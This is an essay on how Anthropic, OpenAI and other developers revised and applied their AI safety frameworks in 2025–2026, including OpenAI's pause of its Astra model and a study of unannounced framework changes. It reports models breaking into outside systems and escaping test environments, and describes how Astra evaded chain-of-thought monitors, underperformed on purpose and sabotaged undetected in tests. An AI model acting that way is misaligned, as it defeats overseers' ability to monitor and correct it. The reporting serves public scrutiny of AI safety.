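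The company also admitted that its thresholds had not worked as planned. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed one, the evidence would be strong enough to persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead, its models reached what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show from those tests that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

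Karnofsky thought a company that paused while the risks were ambiguous would look as if it were crying wolf. He expected competitors to treat the pause as an opportunity and probably find it easier to raise money. GovAI thinks a pause would have been a credible signal that might have spurred governments to act. Both views are guesses, because no company had tried such a pause. Karnofsky's view, which Anthropic shared, also allowed the company to keep selling new models.

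Instead of openly removing the commitment, Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels, which were still barely defined, in a way that made compliance easy. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. GovAI first reacted negatively to version 3.0, but came to prefer that Anthropic openly drop the commitment rather than make a promise it would not keep in practice.

### What the old rule achieved

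Karnofsky argued for weakening the policy, but he also gives the most direct inside evidence that it had constrained Anthropic. He believes that without something very like the RSP, the company would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks on chemical and biological weapons. Researchers prioritized the classifiers that block such requests largely because of pressure from the policy.

Most of the difficulty was organisational. Engineers had to build the classifiers into live products and keep them running cheaply. Other staff dealt with customers whose legitimate requests were blocked, ruled on exemption requests, and made sure partners selling the models elsewhere used the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities and their own ideas about what was dangerous. A declared company goal, with an officer responsible for it, gave them a reason to cooperate.

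Publication also seems to have mattered. In May 2025 Anthropic published a report explaining why it believed its safeguards met the ASL-3 standard. Since then, Karnofsky writes, when someone has proposed loosening a filter, colleagues have often objected that they would have to explain the change publicly in the next update.

He is less enthusiastic about the policy's effect on security. It led Anthropic to concentrate on protecting its weights, especially by limiting how fast data can leave its systems, and he worries that the company neglected ordinary security. He also writes that some staff thought ASL-3 required stopping even skilled employees with authorised access, which he calls unrealistic in the time available. His account lends some support to Ryan Greenblatt's suspicion that Anthropic narrowed its insider standard in May 2025 because it could not meet the old one.

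### How a strict rule can distort the tests

Karnofsky thought the pressure that had produced the classifiers became harmful as the consequences of treating a model as over a threshold grew. Treating Claude Opus 4 as over the biological threshold in 2025 had required a lot of work and annoyed some customers. At the next thresholds, the same decision would have meant stopping development, and the evidence was likely to be just as unclear.

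Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities" and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the temptation.

He had been pushing for this rewrite since February 2025, which gave him a reason to emphasize the old rule's faults. But the admission is also awkward for an employee to make, because the company asks the public to trust its test results. Outsiders cannot check how strong the pressure was.

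Anthropic's conduct in the preceding months is at least consistent with his account. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below the junior researcher threshold, but conceded that this judgment required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for models clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, whether or not they reached the threshold. It was therefore doing much of the work that the threshold would have required without having to declare that a model had reached it.

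If Karnofsky is right, the promise to pause was a real constraint, because a developer would not feel pressure to avoid triggering a rule it could ignore. But the more severe the consequences of crossing a threshold, the less a finding that a model is below it can be trusted. A framework can therefore produce reassuring results if its penalties are severe, its tests are vague, and the developer controls both.

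Another remedy, besides removing the penalty, is to have someone else do the measuring. Karnofsky supported outside review but thought it too experimental to require immediately. No established organisation did this work, and many candidates had connections to Anthropic. Anthropic's employees have friends throughout the AI safety world and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company.

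### The objections

Some of the angriest replies came in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* at LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. One commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and had urged outsiders to hold it to account. The commenter argued that if the promise had always depended on competitors, Anthropic could have said so plainly in the policy. Another wrote that people had made career decisions based on the promise.

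Karnofsky replied that in his writing on if-then commitments, he had always expected enforcement to come from regulation and had generally discussed escape clauses. His 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment supports this, since it suggests wording for an escape clause. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a firmer promise, but was surprised that critics gave so few specific examples of who had promised what.

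That reply is a better defense of Karnofsky's consistency than of Anthropic's. Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that he joined the company full-time in January 2025, after it had made the commitments. What other staff told new employees and supporters in the meantime is a separate question, and it bears on whether anyone should rely on the company's next promise.

Chris Painter of METR raised a different worry with TIME, that without a fixed threshold, the danger could rise a little with each release and never cause alarm. A company that reaches a fixed threshold has to stop and explain itself. Anthropic's answer is its Risk Reports, in which it must acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant risk. GovAI doubts that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while defending a launch would get as much attention as a broken promise to pause.

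Hermle and Leicht had predicted that companies would drop such policies once they became inconvenient. Karnofsky comes close to agreeing. He writes that a company that adopted such a commitment only to look good would probably abandon it as soon as it began to constrain the company, and that he did not believe any leading developer would pause for a significant time because of one. He concluded that companies would lose little by admitting that they would not pause. But the prediction also fits Anthropic, which he regards as sincere. Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause when its leaders thought the expensive thresholds might be two years away.

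Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI developers, wrote that he had been right to call the policy empty. In a LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a reader asked where he had said so in advance. "Empty" is also an overstatement, given the work Anthropic put into ASL-3.

GovAI and several commenters argued that if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve the problem, it should campaign for regulation much harder. Karnofsky had written that "We can't leave this up to the companies", and one commenter wished this point had been more than a single sentence deep in a long post. A defender of the new policy replied that publishing risks and training outside reviewers were ways to prepare for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly for limits on the pace of development that autumn, though much else had changed by then.

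### Four revisions in five months

None of these objections led Anthropic to restore its promise to pause. Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026, but it named outside readers as a cause of only the first revision.

| Version | Main change | Link to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April | Clearer threshold for automated AI research; a statement that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks fit | Anthropic credits readers for both |
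| 3.2, 29 April | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Matches a criticism by GovAI, but Anthropic does not say so |
| 3.3, 26 May | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; revised rules for reports on individual models | None stated |
| 3.4, 8 July | Threshold for automated AI research revised again; new rules on redactions and report dates | "Issues that have come up in discussion", with no indication of whose |

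The statement about pausing changed nothing in practice, because Anthropic had always been free to pause. Version 3.1's other clarification, about the threshold, was a little more significant. Despite the assurances on its website, Anthropic acknowledged in the policy's changelog that it had made "some substantive changes" to the definition.

Version 3.2 did the most to reduce management's control. The policy had required outside review of a Risk Report only under the narrow test about redactions, but version 3.2 lets the Trust order one at any time. GovAI had objected to the narrow test. However, Karnofsky had written on the day version 3.0 came out that the threshold for review should ideally be lower and that a later version might change it, so critics may have sped up a change the company already intended.

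For version 3.3, Anthropic said only that the new weapons threshold would "better track the threat model of concern". The threshold now depends on whether a model could replace the scarce expertise needed to develop new weapons as deadly as COVID-19 or worse. A model meets it if it lets a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists.

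The July change matters more, because the threshold for automated AI research determines which models count as highly capable. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive price. Anthropic also counts it as crossed if AI capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research, provided that automated research is a plausible cause of the faster improvement.

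If developers tripled both the computing power they used and the efficiency of their methods each year, the combined gain would be ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would mean fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity might produce a much smaller gain.

In version 3.4, Anthropic settled a case the older wording had left open, in which progress holds steady only because AI is making up for a slowdown in everything else. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because it is worried about self-reinforcing progress that keeps accelerating. The reasoning is sensible, but it means that AI could be doing a very large share of the company's research without crossing the threshold.

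### Crossing the threshold

Much of Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argues that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably prevent most of the remaining misalignment from causing a catastrophe. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic said that its most capable models did not require a pause with the described safeguards in place. Days later, OpenAI paused some of its own work.

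If Anthropic had instead judged the risk to be high, the old policy would have required it to pause, whereas version 3.4 would have required this only in either of the two situations in the appendix. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, which had seen a private version of the report, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

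METR published its review on 5 November, along with a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The next day Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on that study, wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, had told investors that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it wrote of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider the threshold met, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it filed an amendment saying that it had met the threshold (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

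This seems to fit Karnofsky's prediction, since Anthropic declared that it had crossed a major threshold, on evidence it could have called inconclusive, when the finding no longer required a pause. But it is a poor test of his theory because Anthropic may have had other reasons to make the announcement. Companies that mislead investors about serious risks can face lawsuits, and METR had just said publicly that the threshold might already have been crossed. The announcement might also have helped to sell shares. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute accused Anthropic of telling potential investors that AI able to build itself was its competitive advantage, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news report.

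GovAI notes that the threshold in version 3.0 was Anthropic's earlier definition of AI R&D-5, the level at which the old policy required ASL-4 security. Less than nine months after the February rewrite, Anthropic announced that it had met a revised form of that threshold. The old rule might not have applied immediately, because it concerned particular models rather than expected progress, and Anthropic could have tried to use the escape clause. But without the rewrite, it would still have faced a public argument over whether it had to stop, just as it was listing its shares.

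Anthropic did then slow down in some respects. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He also disclosed that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on improving future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that this period could grow. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found 14 days so inadequate that it left him almost speechless.

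These steps may be costly, but they are weak evidence that the published policy constrained Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable". It presents the company's measures as voluntary first steps toward legislation Amodei would like to see, and he hopes to formalise them over time. Until Anthropic does so, it can end them at any time.

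## OpenAI's pause of its Astra model

Six months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, OpenAI faced a similar rule in its own Preparedness Framework. On 7 August 2026 it announced that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached Critical, the framework's top level, for cybersecurity. It stopped part of the work on Astra, tightened security around the rest, and released the model four weeks later. This is the closest any developer has come to delaying valuable work because of a published threshold. But other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, which would have alarmed the company whatever its framework required.

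### What the framework required

In the April 2025 version, which was in force at the time, OpenAI gives two ways for a model to count as Critical in cybersecurity:

- With suitable tools, the model can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working attacks, known as zero-day exploits, without human help.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish.

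OpenAI's fear is that one person with such a model could hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself.

The original framework (OpenAI, 2023) set a much higher bar for zero-day exploits. The model had to produce them "across all software projects", which no test could confirm. Finding valuable exploits in well-defended targets without human help counted only as High. The 2025 rewrite loosened other parts of the framework but made the zero-day threshold easier to reach. It left the condition about new kinds of attack unchanged.

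The two versions also differ in what OpenAI must do once a model gets there.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on further development | OpenAI may continue only if safeguards bring the remaining risk down to High or below | OpenAI must halt until it has specified safeguards and security standards for Critical models |
| Continuing duty | Reasonable assurance that work on new capabilities is safe | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development |
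| When protection is due | By the time the model reaches Critical | When a model has reached Critical, or OpenAI forecasts that it will |

The 2023 and 2025 versions both require a halt in development but set different conditions for ending it. Suppose OpenAI decides that a Critical model needs ten security controls and has installed six of them. Under the 2025 version, the halt ends once OpenAI has listed the ten controls, although it must still judge that the six make development safe enough. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI may continue only if the six have already reduced the risk to High, whether or not it has written the list.

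The 2023 version exempted work that makes a model safer, and called a pause "the last resort (but potentially necessary) option". It also required dependable evidence that the model would not begin Critical-level tasks unless someone told it to. In 2025 OpenAI left the standard for Critical models blank and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

### Four weeks in August

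After several days of tests, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. OpenAI paused "internal activities involving Astra" that did not yet meet its new security controls and let the rest continue. The controls included isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and encryption of the model's weights. OpenAI also set up monitors to read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and to interrupt risky actions.

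On 18 August OpenAI gave more detail about the pause, saying it had suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. A significant number of other jobs were also on hold because staff had not yet moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI prioritised safety research in the move.

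The large run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI said the run was for future versions of Astra, so pausing it slowed the company's next models more than the one it was about to sell.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and described its evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen those flaws during training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed, serious flaws in V8, which runs web pages' code in Google Chrome. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also built complete attacks on a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system.

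This is impressive, but it covers only a few kinds of software, and the threshold refers to "many" systems, so OpenAI could have kept Astra at High while it ran more tests. Instead, in August it read the threshold in the way that made more work for itself, although in February it had read an unclear passage of its framework in the way that let it release GPT-5.3-Codex without further safeguards. A Critical rating publicizes a model's capabilities, but OpenAI could have announced the test results without pausing Astra.

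OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

### What the pause cost

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it published few figures. It gave no original launch date for Astra, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 27 days between the first announcement and the release were delay.

The only firm figure is the 20% overhead for monitoring. Constantin called this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it because the 20% applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors. If the monitored work uses 100 chips, the monitors need about 20 more. If that work is a third of everything the company runs, monitoring adds less than 7% to the total load. The true share is not public, and OpenAI said the overhead varied a lot between jobs.

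The expense continued after the launch. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said the company was also monitoring customers' use of Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever the model used tools, "with significant compute cost". According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, a spokesperson told The Register that OpenAI would not pass the cost of safety monitoring directly to customers, which would mean that it reduces OpenAI's own margins.

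OpenAI also warned customers that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to hacking. Users of ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but for businesses that build on the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. These interruptions are a real drawback in a product whose selling point is that it can work alone for hours.

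OpenAI also kept Astra's strongest hacking abilities from most buyers. It gave them to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to people who defend computer systems, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged the limits would block some legitimate efforts to find and fix flaws.

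OpenAI's pause of Astra was a larger sacrifice than any on record for xAI or Google. It was also larger than any Anthropic is known to have made for Claude Opus 4, whose safeguards do not seem to have delayed it.

### The threshold or the break-in?

OpenAI tightened its security twice that summer, first after the July break-in and again after it rated Astra. Much of the press treated the two as a single pause, but OpenAI's own posts make it possible to separate most of the steps.

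| Step | What OpenAI linked it to |
|---|---|
| Stopping research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | The July break-in |
| Two-week pause in some frontier training, including some of Astra's | The July break-in |
| Monitoring of all training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as Sol | Both |
| Hold on the largest training run, until 28 August | New security rules, and a need for more evidence of alignment |
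| Pause of Astra work that fell short of the new controls | The Critical threshold |
| Monitoring of everything else Astra does with tools inside OpenAI | The Critical threshold |
| Limits on who can use Astra's strongest hacking abilities | Astra's abilities in cybersecurity |

The two-week training pause drew the most attention, but it is the weakest evidence that the framework constrained OpenAI. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that the pause had followed the break-in and was meant to harden its training systems, although Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the framework had committed the company to pausing development once a model reached the threshold. The slowdown had also begun before the public heard about Astra's rating. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, earlier in the week of 7 August,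 a member of OpenAI's technical staff told the Black Hat security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

OpenAI's own statements made its reasons less clear. On 18 August it cited both the break-in and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down, but told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

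The clearest evidence of the framework's influence is that OpenAI treated Astra differently from its other models. The break-in could explain the monitoring of training and tests, which covered every model at least as capable as Sol. On 7 August OpenAI extended the monitoring to all other tool use by Astra, but not by any other model. Astra had played no part in the break-in, and OpenAI tied the extra requirement to its finding that the model might be Critical. Without a framework, a worried developer might still have monitored the model most capable of hacking more closely, but it would have been less likely to do so on the day it announced a formal rating.

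OpenAI also faced political pressure. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" that it planned to delay the release. Nothing in that account suggests that the government asked for the delay, but officials were then designing a process for evaluating models before release and had briefed selected companies on it the same week. Members of Congress were also calling for new measures, including an AI Kill Switch Act, according to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office. OpenAI therefore had good reason to show that it could restrain itself.

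OpenAI also had to keep its staff and prepare to sell shares. Several senior safety people had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused, though he considered the effort legitimate.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a broader reason. He wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", and told the newsletter Sources that its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". The cybersecurity threshold covers what a model can do, not whether it behaves as intended, so concern about misalignment could have justified a slowdown even if Astra had been weak at hacking.

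OpenAI would probably have overhauled its security after July even without a framework. But the threshold probably determined which model faced the strictest rules, and it gave the company a reason to tell the public within a day. Because the text was public, Axios could report that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, so the company would have had to explain itself if it had carried on as before.

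### Late and partial

The AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish criticised the pause for coming late, and the timing gives his criticism some support. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, OpenAI's models escaped their test environments at least three times in the three weeks before the announcement, each time with safeguards deliberately lowered.

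The framework's wording also supports Ladish. The 2023 text required OpenAI to have protections ready by the time a model reached Critical, and the 2025 text required it to add safeguards once it forecast that a model would reach that level. In August, OpenAI was still installing safeguards after the test results had come back, and eleven days later many jobs did not yet meet the new standard. OpenAI could answer that the evidence had emerged only "over the past few days" and that it acted overnight. That answer would defend its speed but concede that its forecasting had failed. The company had already admitted to underestimating the model that escaped in July.

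Another objection is that OpenAI did less than it had promised. Training and tests of Astra that met the new controls continued. On a strict reading, the 2023 rule allowed this only if the controls had already reduced the remaining risk to High, and OpenAI published no such rating. OpenAI could cite the exemption for safety work, which covers some of what continued, but it did not describe all of it as safety work.

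Whether OpenAI broke the applicable 2025 rule depends on two details. The first is when the duty to halt began. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability, and on 1 September that it did. If the duty began only with the confirmed rating, no halt was required, because OpenAI had its new controls in place by then. But waiting for certainty would defeat the purpose of a safety rule, and OpenAI had not waited in February, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because of the same kind of uncertainty.

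The charge also depends on when OpenAI finished specifying its standard for Critical models. On 18 August it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements in the weeks since the break-in. If it had defined them by 7 August, the framework allowed it to continue the work that met them; otherwise, the framework called for a complete halt. OpenAI has not given the date, so the charge remains plausible but unproven.

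Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and put less weight on its length. She argued that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. By that test, the pause should be judged by how safe Astra was when OpenAI released it.

OpenAI reported that Astra showed large improvements over Sol. When testers used jailbreaks to ask for forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also gave both models the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the July break-in, and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Sol went after the targets in 56% of the trials, and Astra in none. The 2023 framework had required evidence that a model will not start a dangerous attack on its own. This result is close to that, though it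 comes from a simulation that OpenAI designed and ran.

The pause cannot account for all of Astra's better behaviour, which OpenAI attributed to several long-running projects. Some of these changed the data used in the earliest stage of training, well before August.

Monitoring, OpenAI's main new safeguard, works less well on Astra, the model that prompted the company to expand it, than on Sol. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI judged that Astra was still safe enough to release because it broke rules less often and other protections were in place. The framework sets no limit on how far monitoring may weaken, so the decision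 depended on how OpenAI interpreted "sufficiently minimize".

### The preparedness team and the promised rewrite

There were also doubts about who was applying the framework. On 17 August, The Next Web relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. The 2023 framework had assigned that team to run the tests and report monthly to the company's leaders.

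The day after the Financial Times reported the break-up, OpenAI denied it. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, according to an update to Constantin's (2026) article, *OpenAI preparedness team*. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The two accounts differ less than the headlines implied, because both describe senior staff with separate responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI said these people all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin worried that no single team now had the whole picture. Someone at OpenAI still tested Astra and raised the alarm about a week after the reported break-up. The cybersecurity part of the system was therefore working, but this is little evidence of how well OpenAI handles dangers that span several areas.

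On 18 August OpenAI also announced that it would rewrite the framework. It told reporters that most of the document dated from 2023, when Critical models were hypothetical, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In its own post, OpenAI said the new version would combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment. The existing framework concentrates on what the company must do before release, but events in July had shown that a model can cause harm outside the company while still in testing.

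In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to make such an update before any model reached Critical. This was an expectation rather than a commitment, so the delay did not quite break a promise. But it meant that OpenAI worked out the standard for its most dangerous models while it already had one and wanted to release it.

Since then OpenAI has published parts of a new approach. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September), it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power companies prepare. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) set out how the company contains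 models during research, tests them before internal use and monitors them after release.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. It published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, before it announced the rewrite, so that document cannot be the promised replacement. The rule to halt at Critical therefore remains in the framework, but its standard is still unspecified, and OpenAI described the controls it accepted for Astra in a series of blog posts. If OpenAI relaxes one of these controls for the next Critical model, critics will have to work out which post, if any, described the binding requirement.

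## How many changes to the frameworks outsiders could see

Critics found most of the changes described so far one at a time, often because a launch had prompted them to reread the framework. In September 2026 Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, counted such changes systematically by comparing successive versions of each framework. Zhu also examined how many of the changed commitments a reader could have learned about from the company's own account of the revision.

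Of the twelve developers with a framework, five (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia) had never issued a second numbered version. The other seven had together produced 19 pairs of successive versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve of these pairs: four from xAI, two each from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one each from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver.

### What counted as a silent change

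A commitment here is any statement of what the company will do, whether it says "must", "may" or something in between. Zhu looked for each old commitment in the new version and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document or a list of recommendations. Zhu counted commitments that appeared only in the new version as additions, and those that became stronger in one respect but weaker in another as weakened.

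A change was material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, how much the company discloses, or what follows from a test result. Rewording with the same force did not count. Dropping an item from a list introduced by "including" was material because the company had promised to cover every item on the list, but dropping an item introduced by "for example" was not, as long as the rule itself remained.

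Zhu then compared each material change with the company's account, which could be a changelog, an announcement or a redline. Zhu counted a change as announced if someone who read only the account would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. A change was partly announced if the account referred to the commitment, or to its type, but not to how it had changed, and silent otherwise. Microsoft, for example, used to review its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not that reviews became less frequent, so this change was partly announced.

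The study reports two rates, which differ in how they treat partly announced changes:

- Strict rate = (partly announced + silent) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite of its framework contained 42 material changes. OpenAI announced 18 of them in its changelog, partly announced 14, and left out the other 10. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is 24 of 42, or 57%. The lenient rate, which counts only the changes left out entirely, is 10 of 42, or 24%.

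### What the count found

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
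| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

On the strict reading, 64% of material changes were silent (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%), compared with 30% on the lenient reading (26% to 35%). The two readings differ on about a third of material changes, where the company named the type of commitment affected but didn't say how it had changed.

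xAI is missing from the table because it published no account of any of its four revisions, which left nothing to compare with the text. Leaving it out makes the industry look more open than it is. Zhu found 88 material changes in those revisions, and counting them all as silent would raise the two rates to about 71% and 43%.

The rates also depend on how finely one divides a document, because loosening a three-part promise can count as one change or three. When Zhu grouped the changes by section, and counted a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

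Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them (70% to 80%). This figure leaves out 173 commitments that companies added, 57 of them in Meta's revision. Including them lowers the share to about 48%, but an added commitment can be as soft as "may consider", so additions don't necessarily make up for losses.

Companies were also less open about weakening a promise than about strengthening one. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The pattern held in seven of the eight revisions, although some had only two or four strengthenings to compare. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%, so companies were about as likely to leave out a strengthening altogether as a weakening. But when they did mention a change, they were more likely to give its direction if the rule had become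 stricter.

Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may just be more enthusiastic about what they have added. Research on the Challenger space shuttle disaster suggests another possible explanation. It found that specialised staff could each see a few departures from the rules, but nobody saw the total. This might explain why companies leave out so much, but not why they are vaguer about changes that weaken their frameworks.

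### What the changes looked like

In September 2025, Google DeepMind changed a few words in its framework that made one threshold harder to check. In version 2.0, a model crossed the threshold for speeding up AI research if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, the model must have "been used" in this way, and progress must be "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google's announcement said that it had "sharpened" its definitions, so Zhu coded the change as partly announced.

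With the old wording, an outsider could estimate how fast AI had improved from 2020 to 2024 and argue about whether the pace had since doubled. The new wording gives no number or fixed period, and it no longer covers a model that could accelerate research but that nobody has yet used for it. Under the study's own rule, "2x" would count as only an illustration because it followed "e.g.", but removing the baseline and the word "can" still changed the threshold.

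In an older example, version 2.0 of Anthropic's framework, from October 2024, replaced the company's original commitment to pause with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Anthropic could do this through temporary measures that gave the same assurance as the missing safeguards. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account. Anthropic could reply that equal assurance means equal protection, and later versions still required a pause in some cases. Even so, Anthropic had begun to soften the promise 16 months before openly dropping it.

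In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models before release. The 2025 version has only a clause that leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, and this change is not among the twelve items in the changelog.

Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the version number, mostly to fix spelling or formatting. But Meta's March 2025 replacement narrowed its framework to models that exceed the current frontier, while the original had also covered models that match it. Meta also reworded the condition that would stop a release.

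### Why redlines matter

A redline avoids much of this problem because it marks every edit, including those the company did not think worth mentioning. Anthropic is the only developer that publishes redlines, and has done so for five of its eight revisions. The study counts none of the changes in those five as silent.

Zhu checked that assumption on one of them, the update from version 3.0 to 3.1, which contained five material changes among 61 commitments. The redline marked all five. Without it, readers would have had only Anthropic's changelog and the short history on its website, which together failed to disclose two of the five changes on a strict reading and one on a lenient reading. The redline showed that those two commitments had changed, but Anthropic never said whether they had become stronger or weaker.

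Anthropic's largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0, had no redline. The company published more than 14,000 words about it, mostly explaining why it was loosening its unilateral commitments, but fully announced only 28 of the 86 material changes. It did not mention that it had stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than its basic standard. It also moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document without telling readers where to find them. A redline of such a thorough rewrite would have marked almost everything, so readers would also have needed a list of the important changes. Zhu thinks the law should require such a list.

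Longer accounts were not clearly more complete. Revisions whose accounts contained more separate items tended to have lower strict rates (rank correlation −0.58), but eight revisions are too few to rule out chance. The correlation also shrinks to −0.13 when the number of items is divided by the number of changes to be covered.

### How far to trust the numbers

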